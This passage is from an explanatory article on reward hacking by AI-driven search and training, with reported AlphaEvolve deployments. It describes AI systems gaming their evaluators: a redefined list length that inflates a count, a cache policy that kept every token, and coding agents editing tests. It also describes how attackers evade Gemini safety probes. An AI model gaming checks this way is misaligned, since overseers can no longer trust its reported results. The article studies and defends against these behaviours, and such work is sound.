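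Inoculation requires the developer to anticipate the unwanted behaviour and control the training prompts. Giving the model permission to hack can also make it learn the hack sooner. If the unwanted trait is complex, the developer may need to describe it precisely rather than give a general instruction.

Jose and Stastny tried to avoid the need for special training prompts by teaching the model in advance that reward hacking was acceptable. They fine-tuned it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and repair flaws. The model adopted this view in conversation and defended it in debates. But after reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than a model that had not been trained on the documents. Misalignment scores in individual runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 without them.

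Some of the difference was present before reinforcement learning, because the documents alone raised misalignment on one test. The two groups still differed when Jose and Stastny left that test out. They suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link between hacking and misalignment instead of replacing it.

In another experiment, however, Jose and Stastny created a new link by training a model on documents that associated reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences. After the model learned to hack through reinforcement learning, it judged actions this way more often. Neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning had this effect alone. A developer who checks only what the model says about hacking could therefore misjudge how later training will change it.

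### Labels and auditors

Another remedy is to tell the model how reliable the scoring is. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) adds labels describing the evaluation to the training examples, so that the model can learn how behaviour should differ between weak and strong evaluation. The method is meant to use a flawed reward as a guide to the behaviour that a better evaluation would favour, whereas inoculation is meant to cut off what the model learned from the flawed reward. The researchers present their two small experiments only as initial evidence.

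A developer can also train a second model to detect hacking. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) pairs a model that learns to exploit rewards with an auditor that learns to recognise the exploits. Training the first model to cheat on code raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training it to be sycophantic raised its rate of cheating on code from 4.2% to 28.3%.

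The auditor transferred less well when one of the two kinds of hacking was cheating on code. Its accuracy, measured as the chance of ranking a random hack above a random honest output, was 0.55 to 0.62 in those cases, compared with 0.75 to 0.77 between sycophancy and a bias towards long answers. Guessing would give 0.5. An auditor trained on sycophancy still reduced cheating on code from 61.3% to 48.2%, but a developer would need examples of cheating on code to detect it reliably.

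## Reports from systems in use

Companies now run programs selected by evolutionary search, and at least one of these programs has been in use for more than a year. Everyday use tests a program on cases that played no part in its selection. However, most reports come from the developers, who usually give the size of an improvement without explaining how they measured it.

### AlphaEvolve in Google's data centres and chips

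The best-supported claim concerns Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google DeepMind's post *AlphaEvolve* (May 2025) describes a simple scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found and that Google had used in production for over a year. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, so the same machines can complete more jobs. A rule that only suited the jobs used to select it would probably have lost its advantage as the workload changed. The post doesn't explain how Google estimated what would have happened without the rule.

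AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for multiplying matrices. After the altered circuit passed checks that it still worked correctly, Google added the change to the design of a future TPU, its AI chip. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), chief scientist Jeff Dean says that a circuit proposed by AlphaEvolve is now in the silicon of the next-generation TPU. Neither post gives a figure for the space or power saved.

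AlphaEvolve made one matrix-multiplication routine in Gemini's training software 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the routine took up only about 5% of training time. Many other claims give only the gain in one component, which can be far larger than the gain for the whole system.

### Claims from customers

Google offered AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) and to everyone on its cloud service in July 2026. Customers write their own evaluators and run them on machines of their choice, so the quality of the evaluators depends on the customer. Coolblue, an online shop, scored its sales forecasts over 7 and 28 days and added a strict penalty for forecasts that were too low, because those would leave it short of stock.

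*Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) presents results from 16 organisations. The table combines some of these with claims from Google DeepMind's two posts.

| Use | Reported gain | Where the gain was measured |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling in Google's data centres | 0.7% of computing resources recovered | Production |
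| Gemini training | 1% less training time | Apparently production |
| FlashAttention, a routine in language models | Up to 32.5% faster | Speed of the routine alone |
| Google's Spanner database | 20% less surplus data written to storage | Not stated |
| Finding workable settings for a power grid | Success rate above 88%, up from 14% | Performance of a trained neural network, with no use on a live grid reported |
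| Correcting DNA sequencing errors | 30% fewer errors in detecting variants | Not stated |
| Kinaxis, supply-chain forecasts | Over 22% better on key accuracy measures | Early tests on benchmark datasets |
| Coolblue, sales forecasts | Over 5% less error | Comparison with the production forecast, test period not stated |
| FM Logistic, warehouse routes | 10.4% more efficient | Not stated |

Readers can't tell whether most of these results were tested on data already used in the search. This matters less for speed than for forecasting. Klarna, a payments company, reports that AlphaEvolve doubled the training speed of a large model and improved its quality after trying nearly 6,000 programs. Chance is very unlikely to explain a doubling in speed, but it could easily make the best of 6,000 programs appear slightly more accurate than it is.

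Companies also choose which results to publish, which creates an optimiser's curse among the reports. Suppose 200 customers try a search that has no real effect, and their measured gains vary by chance with a standard deviation of 4%. If only the 16 with the largest gains report their results, their average gain will be about 7%. This kind of selection could explain the Coolblue result, but not the larger gains in the table. Summaries can also overstate the gains. The 2026 post credits the advertising company WPP with accuracy gains of 10%, while WPP's own statement gives 5 to 10%, depending on the use.

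Neither Google post about customers gives the number who tried AlphaEvolve without success. The 2025 post does give success rates for mathematics, where AlphaEvolve was tried on over 50 open problems. It matched the best known solution on about 75% of them and beat it on 20%.

Researchers at Old Dominion University report that AlphaEvolve rediscovered a mortality formula from the 1990s "with no prior knowledge of that literature". But the training data for the underlying Gemini model probably included descriptions of the formula, so the result is weak evidence that AlphaEvolve discovered it independently.

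### Parallel sampling in commercial models

AI companies also use parallel sampling in their general-purpose models. When Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, it reported results on SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per issue and with several. When it sampled several attempts, it discarded those that broke the project's visible tests and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. The score of the smaller model, Sonnet 4, rose from 72.7% to 80.2%. The improvement shows that a learned scorer can help with real software issues, but Anthropic measured it on a benchmark, not in customers' work.

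Google's Deep Think and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, both released to subscribers in 2025, also explore several lines of reasoning in parallel. In their announcements, the companies explain little about how these systems reach a final answer, so readers can't tell how much of the benchmark scores is due to selection rather than a stronger model or longer reasoning.

### Case studies in computer systems

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, describe 11 case studies in *Barbarians at the Gate*, mostly run with OpenEvolve and mostly scored in simulators. They argue that such problems suit automated search because a computer can run each candidate on recorded workloads and measure the result. They consider it easy to check, for example, whether a load balancer has scheduled every task. The transaction-scheduling exploit described earlier succeeded because an evaluator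 lacked a check of this kind.

In one case study, a program had to finish a computing job by a deadline as cheaply as possible. Cloud companies rent out spare machines, called spot instances, at 60 to 90% below the normal price, but can take them back at any time, and each interruption causes a delay. When a job fell behind, the best published policy used every spot instance available, including ones that soon disappeared. The evolved policy tracked recent availability and waited for a more stable period if time allowed. It saved 7% more on average. The search used only 30% of the recorded workloads and the final test used all of them, so most of the test cases were new.

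In another study, the program had to spread the parts of a large language model evenly over several processors. The evolved program rearranged them in 3.7 milliseconds, compared with 19.6 for an unpublished program from a leading AI laboratory, and balanced the load equally well in a 168-line simulator. That is about five times as fast, although the paper's summary of results lists only a twofold improvement.

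Different students ran these case studies with different settings. A second paper, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), is more systematic. It compares OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA, a method in which the model analyses earlier results in writing. The researchers ran each method three times on ten tasks, with 100 iterations per run. The table gives the average scores with GPT-5 on six of the tasks.

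| Task | Better | Best human design | OpenEvolve | GEPA | ShinkaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing faulty network measurements | Higher | 0.822 | 0.930 | 0.916 | 0.923 |
| Placing models on processors | Higher | 21.9 | 26.2 | 26.2 | 26.3 |
| Spot instances, several regions | Lower | 92.3 | 81.5 | 79.5 | 79.8 |
| Spot instances, one region | Lower | 101.7 | 112.7 | 99.1 | 107.2 |
| Moving data between clouds | Lower | 626 | 927 | 690 | 955 |
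| Coordinating a team of agents | Higher | 0.380 | 0.333 | 0.290 | 0.271 |

All three methods beat the human design on the first three tasks, though the researchers had adapted the human design for the third task themselves because no published policy existed. All three did worse than the human design on the last two tasks. With spot instances in one region, OpenEvolve's average was also worse than the human design, although OpenEvolve had produced the 7% improvement in the first paper. The earlier search ran for 400 iterations and used a different mix of models, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that the 7% came from a successful search and that users shouldn't expect as much from a typical one.

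### Berkeley's advice on evaluators

Cheng and colleagues conclude from both papers that the evaluator limits how good a selected program can be. They recommend testing candidates on varied workloads, including unusual cases, to prevent overfitting. Their experiments support this. When the search used only one pattern of spot-instance availability, the resulting policy did worse on other patterns.

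To prevent reward hacking, Cheng and colleagues recommend measuring correctness, efficiency and robustness separately and adding tests designed to expose cheating. In one search, programs meant to detect failures in a group of agents skipped a stage of the evaluation and still scored highly. The advice comes from experience with such cases, and Cheng and colleagues did not measure how much hacking it prevents.

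They also suggest evaluating candidates in stages, starting with a rough cost estimate, then increasingly realistic simulators, and finally the real system. Only tests on the real system can reveal errors in the simulators.

When a program has several goals, someone must also decide how to weigh them. In the load-balancing study, the score gave equal weight to balance and speed, and the researchers found it hard to justify any weighting. They propose asking users to choose between pairs of programs and learning the weights from their choices. That would replace a formula that people can inspect with a learned reward model, which could have the flaws of other reward models.

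### Mathematicians and the redefined list

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. The mathematicians published several papers on their findings. They also often encountered reward hacking, and one said that when a search seemed to be doing well, "it was cheating".

In one experiment, AlphaEvolve created a new type of list and redefined its length. This can work without any access to the evaluator's code. Suppose the task is to find as many points as possible that satisfy some condition, and the evaluator calls `len()` on the returned list. In Python, an object's class can define what `len()` returns, so the result for a list of 20 points can be 1,000. The evaluator can prevent this by copying the points into an ordinary list and counting them itself.

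Other difficulties came from scores that gave the search too little guidance. One mathematician wanted to slice every edge of a shape with as few flat cuts as possible. A score that counted only complete solutions did not reward partial progress, so a member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested allowing missed edges but penalising them heavily. The size of the penalty affects whether an incomplete solution can rank above a complete one. Suppose lower scores are better, each cut adds 1 point, and the penalty is 50 times the share of edges missed. Five cuts that miss 1% of the edges then score 5.5 and rank above a complete solution with six cuts, which scores 6. With a factor of 200, the five cuts score 7 and rank below it. The mathematician warned that solving 99% of such a problem can be very different from solving all of it. Users also tracked separate scores that counted only solutions without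 violations.

Participants mostly began with short experiments, looked at pictures of the results and corrected the task before starting searches that lasted several days. They sometimes let a search continue after it found a good result, to see whether a simpler solution would appear or whether the first had been lucky. The study's evidence comes mainly from interviews and messages, and it does not report how many experiments involved reward hacking or failed for other reasons. Its researchers work at Google DeepMind, which makes AlphaEvolve.

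### A cache policy that kept everything

Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, searched for ways to save memory in language models. A model stores intermediate results for every token of its prompt in a key-value cache, which can take up more memory than the model's weights. An eviction policy determines which tokens' results to discard. The evaluator measured how well the model answered questions after those results were discarded.

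During one search, an edit deleted the code that limited how many tokens the policy kept. The new policy kept all of them and scored very highly because the model had lost no information. The score measured only the quality of the answers, and the evaluator did not check whether the policy had saved any memory.

Poudel and colleagues then made the evaluator check each policy's output before scoring it. A policy that selects individual tokens must return exactly the permitted number, with no repeats, or the evaluator rejects the output as invalid. Whole blocks of tokens rarely add up to the exact limit, so the stated rules for policies that select blocks require a non-empty selection of valid tokens but don't set an exact total. These rules rely on the block-selection code to stay within the memory limit.

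An earlier policy had failed in a different way. The search had selected it for discarding 12% of the cache, and it scored 85.5 on a benchmark of long prompts. When the researchers made it discard more, it fell behind existing methods, by about 20 points at 25% and about 40 points at 83%. The scores were accurate for the setting the search used, and the policy failed because of distribution shift.

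The researchers therefore redesigned the policy and searched again at 83%. The final version did better than the existing methods they tested whenever it discarded at least 75% of the cache, on two models and two prompt lengths. That is good evidence of transfer on this benchmark, but the policy did worse than an existing method at understanding long documents. Most of the improvement came from the researchers' redesign, since the new starting program already scored about 91.2 and the final search added only 0.2.

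### Probes for monitoring Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design safety monitors called probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, in this case to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It needs very little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. AlphaEvolve started from an existing design and searched for one with fewer errors, counting both false alarms and missed attacks.

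The researchers' test set for the probes included long prompts, known jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and attacks generated by an automated system, none of which appeared in the training or validation sets. Training on long prompts would have raised costs more than tenfold and made the AlphaEvolve search much more expensive.

One evolved design beat the baselines in this test, with an estimated probability above 95% that the difference was real. This is better evidence for transfer than most reports of AlphaEvolve's results provide. Kramár and colleagues still describe the result as early, and their main choice was a probe they had designed themselves. Their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini, but they don't claim that the evolved design is among them.

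Simple best-of-n also helped. A probe's quality depends on the random seed used in training, so the researchers trained many copies and kept the one that did best on the validation set. The selected probes also did better on the test set. But none of the techniques greatly reduced the success of attackers who adapt to the probe. Such an attacker can search for the probe's errors by rewording a request until the probe misses it.

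### Defences against exploited scorers

The AlphaEvolve interface has an agent that checks the evaluator for known weaknesses before a search begins, using a list compiled by the AlphaEvolve team. Users can also run a quick test on a few candidates. The agent caught common problems, but reward hacks still appeared often during the searches. Checking for known weaknesses is unlikely to catch a new trick, such as a list with a false length. The study had no comparison group without the agent, so the number of hacks it prevented is unknown.

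Developers can also have a second model inspect the winning programs after the search. In 2025, researchers tested this with EvilGenie, a benchmark on which coding agents can easily cheat by editing test files or writing the expected answers into their programs. A model judge that read the agents' work detected clear cases of cheating very well, and adding held-out tests improved detection only a little.

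One likely reason is that the code often shows whether a failure came from a cheat or an honest mistake, whereas a failed held-out test doesn't. Held-out tests also miss any exploit that works equally well on new cases. A scheduler that drops transactions will finish early on new workloads too, and a cache policy that keeps every token will answer new questions well. Held-out tests are still useful against overfitting, as with Poudel and colleagues' earlier policy.

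If an inspection finds an exploit, the developer can add the missing check and rerun the saved candidates. In Oved and colleagues' audit of transaction scheduling, doing so removed nearly all of AdaEvolve's apparent lead. Rerunning them takes far less compute than a new search, but it can't recover the good programs that the search might have found if it hadn't used its budget on exploits, so after a serious exploit the developer may need to repeat the whole search.

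Protecting the evaluator's files is necessary but not sufficient. AlphaEvolve can't change the evaluation function but still exploited flaws in it, as did the agents in the Harmony Harness experiments. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes earlier defences as manual and task-specific. It proposes a loop in which one agent attacks the scorer and another repairs it, so that developers can find weaknesses before a search exploits them. The loop can remove only the weaknesses the attacking agent finds, so a stronger model may still find others.
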